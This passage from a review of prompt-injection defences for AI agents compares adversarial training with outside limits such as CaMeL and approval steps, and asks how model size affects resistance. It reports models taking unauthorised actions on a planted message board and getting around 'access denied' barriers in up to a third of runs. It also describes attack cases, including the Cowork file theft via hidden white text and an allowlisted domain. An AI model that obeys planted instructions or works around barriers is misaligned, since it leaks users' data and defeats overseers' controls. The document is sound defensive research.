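In that loop, the attacking model's parameters never change. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), also at OpenAI, trained the attacker too in *GPT-Red*. In each round, the attacker, called GPT-Red, is given a realistic scenario, such as a web search or a mailbox, and may edit one thing that the defending model will read. GPT-Red is rewarded if the defender follows the planted text, and the defender is rewarded for resisting and finishing its original task. Reinforcement learning updates both models, so each faces a stronger opponent as training goes on. In a smaller controlled run with a less powerful GPT-5-series model as defender, this method made the defender more resistant than training against attackers that did not learn.

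OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. When the researchers attacked the trained model with GPT-Red in scenarios from the late-2025 competition, fewer than 4% of attacks succeeded, a lower rate than for any earlier OpenAI model they tested. Training GPT-Red took about as much computing as the reinforcement learning for one of OpenAI's recent flagship models. A large company can pay for that once and use the attacks to train all its models, including the cheapest. The developer of a free 4-billion-parameter model probably can't, which may be why the small downloadable models did so badly in Microsoft's market.

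### Training on pairs of responses

Preference training does not need a live attacker or a program that marks responses. The developer prepares a prompt that contains a conflict, one response that does the right thing and one that gives in. Training makes the first response more likely relative to the second. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used about 8,700 such examples with five levels of authority, and it too added about 2,000 harmless cases to prevent needless refusals. Meta trained its Meta-SecAlign models in the same way on prompts with planted instructions. The preferred response carries out the user's task, and the rejected one obeys the planted instructions.

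Training a model to resist prompt injection works well against familiar attacks but much less well against an attacker that adapts. *PISmith* (2026) trained an attacking model against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, and the attacks succeeded on 87% of first tries and on every test case within ten tries. In the late-2025 competition, the larger 70-billion-parameter version was easier to hijack than Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's cheapest model. Dziemian and colleagues kept at most nine successful attacks per model and scenario, which left 217 against Meta-SecAlign and 143 against Haiku 4.5, even though Meta-SecAlign faced fewer scenarios because it cannot read images.

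### One objective and four models

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, tested adversarial training on four downloadable models with between 4 and 27 billion parameters. At the core of their method is a reward for each complete run of the agent:

*r* = *U* × (1 − *A*)

*U* is 1 if the agent finishes the user's task and 0 if not, and *A* is 1 if it carries out the attacker's task and 0 if not. The reward is therefore 1 only when the agent finishes the user's task and ignores the injection. An agent that gives up when it sees a suspicious email gets a reward of 0, as does one that forwards the statements.

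The model attempts each attacked task several times. The algorithm scores each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If two of eight attempts earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so the two successful attempts score about +1.7 and the other six about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the choices in the successful attempts and less likely to repeat those in the others.

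A single score for a long run doesn't show where it went wrong, so the researchers added two more signals. The first rewards the model for checking, in its reasoning before it acts, whether the text it has just read contains instructions and whether each planned tool call serves the user's request. Emails may supply facts for the task but may not authorise a new one. This check covers cases that the ranking rule misses. The second signal adjusts the reward for each token of the model's output. The researchers compute how likely the token would have been if the model had been told to ignore the planted text, and divide that by how likely it would have been if the model had been told to obey it. The logarithm of this ratio, which is used to adjust the reward, is positive for tokens that fit the user's task and negative for tokens that fit the attack.

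The table shows results on AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks that the researchers did not use for training. The adaptive attacker rewrote its message up to 248 times per task.

| Model | Ready-made attacks that succeeded, before and after | Tasks the adaptive attacker broke, before and after | Ordinary tasks completed, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
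| Qwen3-4B | 33.3% → 0.5% | Not reported | 61.9% → 64.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% → 0.4% | 17.5% → 2.5% | 40.2% → 41.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 47.3% → 2.2% | 92.5% → 10.0% | 50.5% → 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 17.7% → 0.5% | 70.0% → 5.0% | 93.8% → 92.8% |

Within each model, training cut the success of both kinds of attack by at least six-sevenths and barely changed ordinary performance. Even a 4-billion-parameter model evidently has the capacity to keep track of who asked for what, at least on tasks like these.

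Comparing the rows with one another is riskier. Before training, the 8-billion-parameter Llama looked far more resistant than the 27-billion-parameter Qwen. But Llama could finish only 40% of ordinary tasks, so it may have failed at the attacker's tasks because it lacked the ability, like Qwen3-14b in Microsoft's market. He et al. warn against reading such differences as the effect of a defence. The protection gained from a developer's own training can also vary widely. OpenAI had trained GPT-OSS-20B to follow an instruction hierarchy, yet the adaptive attacker succeeded against it on 37 of 40 tasks.

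The adaptive test was also limited to 40 tasks and an attacking model with 4 billion parameters. A stronger attacker with more tries might do better against the retrained models.

### More attacks, weaker defence

Before building their own method, He and colleagues compared two attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, as sources of training material. Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks, and the researchers kept every attack that worked. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, using the reward *r* alone, and then tested both copies against three new kinds of attack.

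The copy trained on the larger collection did worse. The most effective of the three attacks hijacked it on 47.5% of tasks, compared with 27.5% for the other copy. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* (Zorz, 2026), a news report on the study, gives the counts as 19 and 11 out of 40 tasks. The researchers had picked those 40 because simple attacks worked on them when the model had no protection, so the rates are weak evidence of everyday risk.

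The same pattern appeared in three of the four comparisons, but only this one shows a large gap, 19 to 11. Even a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten if the two results were independent. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was one task with reinforcement learning and two with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy what it did on the same task without an attack. With supervised training on Qwen3-4B, the larger collection did better by one task.

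The researchers' explanation is more convincing than the raw counts. An attack tool is rewarded for succeeding, so once it finds a trick that works, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, it repeats the trick with new wording. PISmith and RL-Hammer both include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording, and RL-Hammer's developers had reported that it satisfied them by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. When the researchers used a language model to sort the attacks by technique, they found that both collections added few new techniques after an early point. They had not checked the language model's grades against human judgments, and they do not claim that repetition is the only cause. Wallace and colleagues had the same problem at OpenAI. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks,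 which they fixed by training against many defenders with different weaknesses.

PIPETTE's own attack tool earns extra reward when an attack succeeds with a technique it has not yet found. It collected 8,299 attacks on Qwen3-4B, more than PISmith did. Against the copy trained on these attacks, the worst attack succeeded on 20% of tasks, or 2.5% with supervised training. A large collection therefore does no harm if it is varied. A buyer learns very little from a developer's statement that its model trained on thousands of successful attacks unless the developer also says how many different techniques those attacks used.

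## The view that safety must come from limits around the model

Some attacks succeeded even against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the late-2025 competition. In tests of Opus 4.5 as a coding agent, the attack success rate rose from 4.7% after one attempt to 63.0% after a hundred. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites those figures to argue that training can make hijacking rarer but can't prevent it entirely. An operator should therefore assume that an attacker will sometimes succeed, and limit what a hijacked agent can do. On this view, the accounting firm can keep its small model as long as the surrounding software stops client statements from reaching strangers.

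Narisetty and colleagues point out that databases became safe from planted commands by separating commands from values, not by getting better at recognising malicious input. Because language models lack that separation, they want ordinary code outside the model to check each tool call. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds its security tools on this principle. Anthropic has said something similar about Cowork, its agent for office work. According to Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch*, the company says the damage depends on what Claude can read and is allowed to do.

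### A file theft that worked on two models

The best example for this view came in January 2026, two days after Cowork was released. *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, by the security firm PromptArmor, describes a user who connects Cowork to a folder of confidential property files and uploads a Word document that supposedly explains how to analyse them. The document also contains instructions in tiny white letters on a white background. When the user asks for the analysis, Cowork sends the largest file it can find to an attacker's account without asking anyone to approve the transfer.

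Anthropic had tried to prevent this kind of theft by letting Cowork contact only a short list of domains. Anthropic's own domain was on the list, and the attacker used it to upload files to their own Anthropic account (Willison, 2026).

PromptArmor ran this demonstration on a Haiku model. It then used a different document, a malicious guide for software developers, to get Opus 4.5 to send out customer records through the same gap. The firm gives no success rates, so Haiku may have been much easier to fool. But both Anthropic's cheapest model and its most capable one were vulnerable, and a check on whose account received the file would have stopped both thefts.

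The case also shows that one careless entry in a list can make a limit fail. Security Boulevard's *Vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Code Shows Up in Cowork* (2026) reports that researchers found the flaw in another Anthropic product in October 2025, and that Anthropic acknowledged but did not fix it.

### Fewer and narrower tools

The simplest limit is to take tools away. If the mail agent can only open and file messages, a stranger can get it to misfile mail but not to send any. If the firm wants the agent to forward invoices, it can provide a tool that sends mail only to the bookkeeper. These limits hold for any model, however small, and the only drawback is that the agent can't do tasks that need the missing tools. Removing tools suits an agent with one job better than a general assistant, whose owner can't predict which tools it will need.

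Researchers have tried to set permissions automatically for each request. One system, Progent, uses ordinary code to check every tool call against a list of rules, but a language model writes the rules and updates them as the agent works. Its developers reported that it cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on AgentDojo, the simulated office tasks that He and colleagues used to test their retrained models. Narisetty and colleagues repeated the experiment on part of AgentDojo, using a 7-billion-parameter model as both agent and rule writer. Attack success fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

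They then tried an attack designed to make the rule writer loosen its rules. It succeeded only 2.6% of the time, perhaps because its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey.

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tested Progent more widely, on 15 downloadable models, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. Fourteen of the 15 models wrote rules that let attacks through. Larger models did not write safer rules. Within the Qwen3 family, the attack success rate under Progent rose from 3.0% with 1.7 billion parameters to 14.2% with 32 billion. Operators would do better to write the permissions by hand, or derive them with ordinary code, than to let the model write its own.

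### Separating the planner from the reader

A more ambitious approach keeps strangers' text away from the model that decides what to do. Willison proposed this in 2023, and CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, added a way to track where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the parts of the original design. In the accounting firm's mailbox, they would work like this:

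1. A planning model receives the firm's instructions, the employee's request and descriptions of the tools, but never an email. It writes a short program that fetches the morning's messages, finds out which client each one concerns, files it, and forwards it to the bookkeeper if it is an invoice.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs something from a message, the interpreter passes the text to a reading model that has no tools. The reading model returns a value, such as a client's name.
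4. The interpreter stores the value with tags that record where it came from and who may read it. Anything that the program computes from the value carries the tags along.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the firm's policy. The policy might forbid sending statements outside the firm, or using an address from an email as a recipient.

The stranger's message can still fool the reading model, but the most that model can do is return a wrong value. The program has no step that forwards client statements, and a returned value can't add one. The policy check covers a separate danger, that the program takes a permitted step with data the attacker chose.

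CaMeL does not guarantee that the agent will do its job correctly. A stranger could still get a fake invoice forwarded to the bookkeeper, because forwarding invoices is part of the program. CaMeL also doesn't protect against misleading summaries. Its developers showed that some information can leak indirectly, for example through errors that an attacker triggers.

With o3, a large OpenAI reasoning model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, while an unprotected agent completed 84%. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as many tokens. The drop in completed tasks is much larger for small models. The table gives Xu and colleagues' averages for the 15 downloadable models. It includes DRIFT, which has the model plan its tool calls and judge any departure from the plan, and CapLite, their own design.

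| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.7% | 59.4% | 28,000 |
| Progent | 4.9% | 43.8% | 63,400 |
| DRIFT | 1.5% | 35.7% | 28,100 |
| CaMeL | 0.1% | 24.9% | 93,700 |
| CapLite | 0% | 28.1% | 17,100 |

CaMeL stopped nearly every attack, but agents using it completed fewer than half as many tasks as they did without it and used more than three times as many tokens. The main problem was that many small models can't reliably write the program CaMeL requires. On eight of the 15 models, more than 15% of runs never produced a working program, and on Granite-4.2-8B, 68% didn't. The researchers had switched reasoning off, which may have made the programs worse.

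Despite these failures, the firm may still be able to use a small model for the mailbox. The firm needs roughly the same program every morning, so a programmer or a large model could write it once and leave only the reading to the small model. Xu and colleagues did not test this arrangement, because they used the same model for every role.

CapLite has the model list its planned actions, rather than write a program or rules, before it reads any outside text. Ordinary code then checks that every recipient, amount and record identifier appears in the user's own request. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, as one would expect, because planted text can't add an action or change its target. It can still influence the wording of a message the agent sends.

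CapLite's drawback is its rigid plan of at most ten tool calls, which can't repeat a step for each message in an inbox. The user must also confirm any identifier that CapLite finds only in the mailbox, so the employee would have to confirm each filing. CapLite is better suited to paying a stated amount to a stated account than to sorting mail.

### When one agent instructs another

Small models often work as subagents, and protecting each agent separately leaves the messages between them unprotected. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants that contained a planted instruction, another sent notifications, and an orchestrator coordinated them. The orchestrator never showed the instruction to its own planning model, but it pasted the database text into its request to the notification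 agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

The researchers' fix is to send instructions and data separately. The interpreter blocks any instruction to another agent that depends on what a tool returned. The researchers tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with each agent protected separately, and 0% with the fix.

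On a set of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent separately lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. The remedy lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Under this design, a small model makes the agent less useful but not noticeably less safe.

### Asking a person first

A firm can also require an employee to approve actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a document outside the company. If ordinary code enforces the rule, no model can take these actions without approval. The approval request should show the actual recipient and attachment, because a hijacked model could write a misleading summary.

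The protection that approval provides depends on the person who gives it. Narisetty and colleagues warn that attackers can target that person's judgment, and that people who see too many requests stop reading them. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, a systematic review by Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), includes 41 defences, ten of which rely on people in some way. Wang, Li and colleagues consider it an open question how willing and able users are to take part.

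Unanswered approval requests also cause tasks to fail. Nobody answered them in the CapLite tests, where they accounted for 8–12% of the failures on ordinary tasks. Approval therefore works best when requests are rare, since an employee might read two a day carefully but probably not two hundred.

### Filters

An input filter examines each message before the model reads it and removes anything that looks like an attack. It is easy to add to any agent, including one with a small model, but it can't guarantee that attacks will be stopped. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested several filters against an attacker that rewrote its message over six rounds, knowing only how often each version had worked. PIGuard had stopped every ready-made attack on GPT-4o mini, but the rewritten attacks succeeded 28.0% of the time. PIGuard and another filter, ProtectAI, also removed text that the agent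 needed, so it completed a quarter to a half fewer ordinary tasks on every model.

The limits on actions held up better. Progent and DRIFT kept attack success at or below 11% for every kind of task, whether or not the attacker adapted.

Filters have particular trouble with business email, where an attack can look like any other request. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested two filters on pairs of professional emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed authority to give instructions. The filters scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

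An output filter checks what the model is about to do or say. Task Shield, for example, uses a language model to judge whether each tool call serves the user's request. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Task Shield made an agent take about three times as long. Because the filter is itself a language model, an attacker might fool it too.

### Tasks that depend on what the agent reads

The main objection to this view is that much useful work requires an agent to act on what it reads. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 41 defences can't, on their own, support tasks in which the user lets the agent decide its next action from what it finds, such as following a coding project's rules file or handling whatever a client has requested. A system that keeps outside text from influencing the plan prevents these tasks as well as the attacks.

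The reviewers tested eight defences on such tasks, using GPT-4o mini. One of them, Progent, almost eliminated attacks that made the agent call the wrong tool, but the agent then completed fewer than 30% of its ordinary tasks. Progent did little against attacks that supplied a false account number or a false fact on which a decision depended, because its rules allowed the resulting tool call.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) contains 60 tasks in which the agent has to change its plan along the way and follow some helpful instructions from outsiders, such as an instruction on a checkout page to log in first. GPT-4o completed 53.3% of the tasks without protection, 30.0% with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and none with CaMeL. The three other models in the main comparison also completed none with CaMeL.

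By the researchers' count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks need this kind of replanning, so good results there are weak evidence of how a system would handle open-ended work. Every AgentDyn task needs it, so CaMeL's score of zero doesn't show that it would fail at routine filing. Training did better than outside limits on the AgentDyn tasks. The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign completed 55.0% of them, although 9.0% of attacks succeeded.

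Open-ended requests are also the most dangerous. On unprotected GPT-4o mini, Ma and colleagues found that ready-made attacks succeeded 87.5% of the time when the user let the content determine the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% for the two more specific kinds of request. Outside limits therefore reduce an agent's usefulness most on the requests where it most needs protection.

Defenders of the view can reply that the program can let an email influence the agent's actions while limiting which actions are possible. Suppose the employee asks the agent to add any meeting requests to the calendar. The program can include that step in advance, and the worst a stranger can do with it is create a false appointment, which the employee can delete. The firm can let emails trigger actions whose risks it accepts, such as this one, and require approval for the rest. Much of the work that Nvidia's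 researchers want to give to small models is repetitive enough to plan this way.

*ARGUS* (2026) describes a more flexible defence that lets the agent respond to what it reads. Before the agent takes any action that changes something, the defence checks whether a complete chain of harmless evidence supports that action. The paper reports a better balance of security and usefulness than existing defences. According to Xu and colleagues, however, language models do the checking, so the protection again depends partly on a model's judgment.

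Narisetty and colleagues, who favour limits around the model, concede that nobody has a principled account of which of these tasks an operator can secure, and they call this the deepest open problem in the field. The accounting firm can set firm limits on an agent that only files mail and sends invoices to one fixed address. If the firm also wants the agent to do whatever clients ask, it needs either an employee who checks the requests or a model that resists manipulation well on its own.

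## Do smaller models resist less than larger ones from the same developer?

Whether small models are easier to hijack is easier to test within one developer's model family, because its models have much more in common than models from different companies. Comparing Claude Haiku 4.5 with GPT-5.4 Nano can't answer the question, since they come from different companies. If OpenClaw's rule is right, the cheapest model in a family should obey planted instructions most often, but if resistance comes from training, models in the family with the same training should do about equally well.

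Models from the same developer can differ in more than size. The developer may spend less on safety training for its cheapest model, or release that model months after the largest one and use newer methods.

### OpenAI's three sizes

OpenAI priced GPT-5.6 "across three model sizes", according to an announcement quoted by Willison, so its price tiers correspond to model sizes. At launch, a million input tokens cost $5 on Sol, $2.50 on Terra and $1 on Luna.

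Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives results for all three on a benchmark from Gray Swan, the security firm that ran the late-2025 competition. The benchmark builds on the work of Dziemian and colleagues but has 28 new scenarios. In these, people attacked leading models that were writing code, calling tools or operating a computer through its screen, and tried to make them do something irreversible, such as leak private data or send money. Anthropic's comparison used 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model.

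OpenAI's own test of indirect injection ranked the same three models in the opposite order, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026).

| Model | Gray Swan benchmark: chance of at least one success in 15 attempts | OpenAI's own test: share of attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 3.77% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | 3.32% |
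| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | 2.94% |

The two columns measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. For 15 attempts to succeed at least once in 43.9% of scenarios, as they did against Luna, at least 2.9% of single attempts must succeed. Luna's rate per attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark could be close to Sol's 3.1% or much higher. If the two rates are close, Luna's failures must have been spread over many more scenarios than Sol's, and Luna would be the worse choice only against an attacker who keeps trying.

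The two tests also use different attackers. People wrote the Gray Swan attacks, while OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues had already used to train GPT-5.6. OpenAI's test therefore partly measures how well each model learned to resist an attacker used in its training. A small model might learn to resist the attacks in its training as well as a large one does, but resist new attacks less well. That would explain both columns, but neither company has tested it.

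Neither ranking is very precise. With 28 scenarios, a gap of 10 to 14 points between neighbouring sizes could arise by chance. The 24-point gap between Sol and Luna is less likely to be due to chance, especially as both models faced the same attacks. The results also depend on the choice of attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) puts Sol at 27.0% within 15 attempts, rather than 20.0%, on a larger set of 1,810 Gray Swan attacks.

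Anthropic tested OpenAI's models through their public interfaces, which may include filters. If Luna's filters are weaker than Sol's, some of the gap comes from the filters rather than the models. Anthropic benefits when a competitor's models look weak, but it has no obvious reason to favor one OpenAI model over another.

In the next generation, resistance to indirect attacks did rise with price in OpenAI's own test. GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of these attacks, GPT-6 Sol 97.13% and GPT-6 Luna 95.80%, according to 鲍's *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's October 2026 results. Attacks thus succeeded 20 times as often against Luna (4.20%) as against Astra (0.21%). The gap was much smaller for direct injection, where Astra and Sol both resisted 99.99% of attacks and Luna resisted 99.79%.

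OpenAI trained Sol and Luna with methods similar to Astra's, so its figures come closer than any other large developer's to comparing model sizes under the same kind of training. The comparison favours OpenClaw's rule, but the models' training may still have differed. OpenAI has not said whether Luna's training included as many attacks as Astra's, and it published Astra's results a month before the others.

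A middle-sized model can also be the most resistant overall. GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest to break of the 24 models in a public challenge that Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* lists for November 2026. Attackers succeeded on 0.3% of attempts, compared with 11.4% for the easiest target, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Gray Swan's challenges collect both jailbreaks and prompt injections, so these rates don't measure hijacking alone.

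### Anthropic's range

Anthropic tested several of its own models on more than one surface. The table gives results for the cheaper Sonnet 5 and for Opus 5 and Mythos 5, all with reasoning on and no extra safeguards. Mythos 5 is better than Opus 5 at some difficult tasks, such as exploiting software flaws.

| Surface and measure | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, attempts that succeeded | 0.31% | 0.56% | 0.45% |
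| Coding, scenarios broken at least once | 7 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Computer use, attempts that succeeded | 2.25% | 0.54% | 0.82% |
| Computer use, scenarios broken at least once | 4 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Browsing, attempts that succeeded | 0.93% | 3.70% | 29.7% |
| Browsing, scenarios broken at least once | 9 of 129 | 11 of 129 | 71 of 129 |
| Gray Swan benchmark, success within 15 attempts | 5.9% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

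Sonnet 5 was the most resistant model in coding and browsing and the least resistant in computer use and on the Gray Swan benchmark. Choosing a higher-tier model would therefore have been right for an agent that operates desktop programs but wrong for one that browses the web. In browsing, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in more than half of the scenarios, so a very capable model can be far easier to hijack than a cheaper one from the same developer.

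Some of these rankings are more reliable than others. For computer use, an automated attacker called Shade, built by Gray Swan, practised on the test scenarios and made 200 attempts at each, but there were only 14 scenarios, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5 differ by three of them. For coding, Shade practised on earlier models before Anthropic used it against the new ones, so a new model that shares the earlier models' weaknesses would do badly whatever its size. The browsing test used attacks by professional testers, with ten attempts in each of 129 environments, and the gap between Mythos 5 and the other two models is much too large to be chance.

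Haiku 5.5, released in October 2026, is the Anthropic model that matters most to the accounting firm. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it largely matched Anthropic's best models under adaptive attack in coding and computer use. It resisted less well than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, and most of its remaining weakness was in operating a computer through its screen.

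"Largely matched" is less informative than a rate, but the models Haiku matched were strong. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, and that fewer than 1% of attempts against Opus 5 succeeded in coding and computer use.

Haiku 5.5 also kept up with the larger models in the adaptive tests, despite being much less capable. In a test of multi-stage cyberattacks, a pre-release version of Haiku completed 3.3% of the challenges, while Sonnet 5.5 completed 46.1% and Opus 5.5 completed 67.6%. This suggests that a model doesn't need to be large to keep track of who asked for what. He and colleagues' experiment also suggests this, because training made a 4-billion-parameter model ignore nearly all ready-made injections.

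The weakness in screen use may be a separate problem. An agent that works from screenshots has to tell a genuine button or system message from text that a stranger has placed on a page, and a small model may read screens less well. Sonnet 5's results fit this explanation in computer use but not in browsing, where some of the attacks also arrived through screenshots. The firm's mail agent receives its messages as text, so Haiku's weak result in screen use may hardly apply to it.

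Pogorelec's figures also show that models from the same developer can rank differently on refusing misuse than on resisting hijacking. In computer-use tests, Haiku 5.5 refused about 82.6% of harmful user requests, more than Sonnet 5.5 or Opus 5.5.

On attacks written by people, a developer's cheaper models have usually done worse than its more expensive ones. Luna did worse than Sol, Haiku 5.5 worse than its larger siblings, and Sonnet 5 worse than Opus 5 on the same benchmark. In the late-2025 competition, attacks also succeeded more often with each step down the Claude range. Gray Swan supplied the attacks in all these cases, so the results are not independent. If its scenarios happen to demand a particular skill, such as reading screens, differences in that skill could produce the same ranking every time.

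### Small models that don't notice the bait

A smaller model sometimes looks more resistant than a larger one from the same developer. OpenAI gave its models a browsing task during which they could find a simulated message board. Messages on the board, apparently from other agents, urged the reader to disclose private information or approve illicit access. OpenAI repeatedly revised the test to make misbehaviour more likely, and counted only runs in which the model found the board.

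| Model | Tried to communicate on the board | Took the unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 0% |

Luna did better than Sol here, and better than Astra if taking part at all counts as a failure. This may be partly because Luna explored less. It found the board in 76% of runs, while every other model found it in at least 96%. OpenAI's counting method prevents this from directly lowering Luna's rates. But a model that explores less may also ignore a message it finds, and an attacker could succeed more often by placing an instruction directly in the task.

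Smaller models were also less likely to bypass barriers in another OpenAI test, where a model met an obstacle such as an "access denied" error that it should have respected. At maximum reasoning effort, the smaller GPT-6 Luna got around the barrier in 15.9% of runs and GPT-6 Sol in 28%. The figures for GPT-5.6 Luna and Sol were 27% and 34%. Nobody was manipulating the models in these runs, but a model that keeps looking for another way to finish its task may be more willing to accept one that a stranger offers.

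The pattern does not hold for all careless behaviour. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on office tasks that had ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions but could always be completed safely. When given no policy on when to ask the user for confirmation, the smallest model, Luna, caused an unintended outcome such as an unauthorised payment or a data leak in 19.7% of cases, compared with 13.5% for the middle-sized Terra and 18.8% for the largest, Sol.

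### Why a larger model can be easier to fool

Two older studies found inverse scaling in tests of manipulation, meaning that larger models did worse than smaller ones. The results are too old to describe today's products, but they help explain why larger models can be either more or less resistant to manipulation.

*Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models under Prompt Injection Attacks* (Sun and Miceli-Barone, 2024) tested models of several families and sizes on translating questions. Some inputs also included an English instruction to answer the question instead. Under certain conditions, larger models were more likely to follow that instruction.

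A model can obey a planted instruction only if it understands the instruction and can carry it out. A very weak model may keep translating because it can't tell that the text contains a different instruction. As models grow, they get better at following instructions, including planted ones. Training that teaches a model whose instructions to follow has to counteract this, and the models in the translation study were built before such training was routine.

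Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, inserted text into the model's own reasoning. They used four kinds of unhelpful thought:

- rambling that contained no information
- thoughts about something irrelevant
- thoughts that changed the question slightly
- thoughts that led to a wrong answer

The models could usually recognise such thoughts as unhelpful when asked to judge them, but often continued from them when they appeared in their own reasoning. Larger models had more trouble than smaller ones recovering from short irrelevant thoughts, even when instructed to re-examine their reasoning. The researchers then inserted thoughts meant to trigger harmful answers, which distracted the smallest models least.

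A stranger who sends an email normally can't write into the agent's reasoning, so this attack threatens the accounting firm less than the planted instruction in the translation study does. It matters more on servers that treat forged message markers as real. The study also tested recovery from a bad line of thought, which a model can do poorly even if it is good at ignoring instructions in emails.

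### What size does to training

The most useful evidence on size comes from *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025), which controlled both size and training. It used two families of downloadable models, Pythia (about 8 million to 12 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 14 billion). Within each family, the developers had used much the same data and design at every size.

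The researchers mostly fine-tuned the models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Each attack added a short string of tokens to the text and succeeded if the model then misclassified it. The simplest attack tried random tokens. A stronger one, called GCG, used the model's parameters to estimate which changes to the string would push the model most towards the wrong answer. It tried some of these changes, kept the best and repeated the process.

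Among models that weren't trained against attacks, larger ones were not consistently harder to fool. Robustness sometimes rose from one size to the next and then fell again. A buyer therefore can't assume that a bigger model is safer if its developer didn't train it to resist attacks.

The researchers then trained the models in rounds. In each round they attacked the current version of the model, added the new attacks to a collection, and trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. Larger models needed fewer examples to reach a given level of robustness, but they used so much more computation per example that the smaller models gained more robustness for the same amount of computation.

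This result partly supports both sides. If a developer trains all its models on the same collection of attacks, the largest should be the most resistant, as OpenClaw would expect. If it uses the same amount of computing to train each model, a small one could match or overtake a larger one. If OpenAI trained Luna and Astra on the same attacks, the difference in GPT-6's scores is roughly what Howe and colleagues would predict, and more training for Luna might close some of the gap.

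Attackers also gained steadily from more compute, whether or not the model had adversarial training. The attacker's gains outpaced the defender's in every model studied. The trends suggested that larger models with adversarial training might eventually give defenders the advantage, but this extrapolates beyond the sizes tested.

The study's conditions were very different from those of the accounting firm's mailbox. Its attacker had full access to the model's parameters, which an outsider doesn't have with Haiku or Luna, and mostly added meaningless strings rather than plausible requests. A spam classifier also never has to decide whose requests to follow.

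### An experiment that would settle it

The commercial comparisons use realistic attacks on models whose sizes and training are secret. Howe and colleagues controlled size and training but used simple tasks. An experiment that combined the strengths of both would look like this:

1. Researchers take one family of downloadable models in five or six sizes, from about 1 billion to more than 100 billion parameters, all trained on the same general data.
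2. They teach every model to do the same agent work and then train it against the same varied set of planted instructions. They do this once with an equal number of examples for each size and once with equal computing, and they keep a copy of each model without the adversarial training.
3. They ask each model, as its legitimate user, to perform the actions that attackers will later try to trigger. Only actions that every model can complete go into the main comparison, so that inability doesn't count as resistance.
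4. A separate attacker adapts to each model, with the same budget of attempts. Replaying one fixed set of attacks would favour whichever model least resembles the one they came from.
5. They repeat the training several times at each size, because two runs of the same recipe can produce models that differ in resistance.

He and colleagues trained several models with the same method. Afterwards, the 8-billion-parameter model withstood an adaptive attacker better than the two larger models did, but the three models came from different families.

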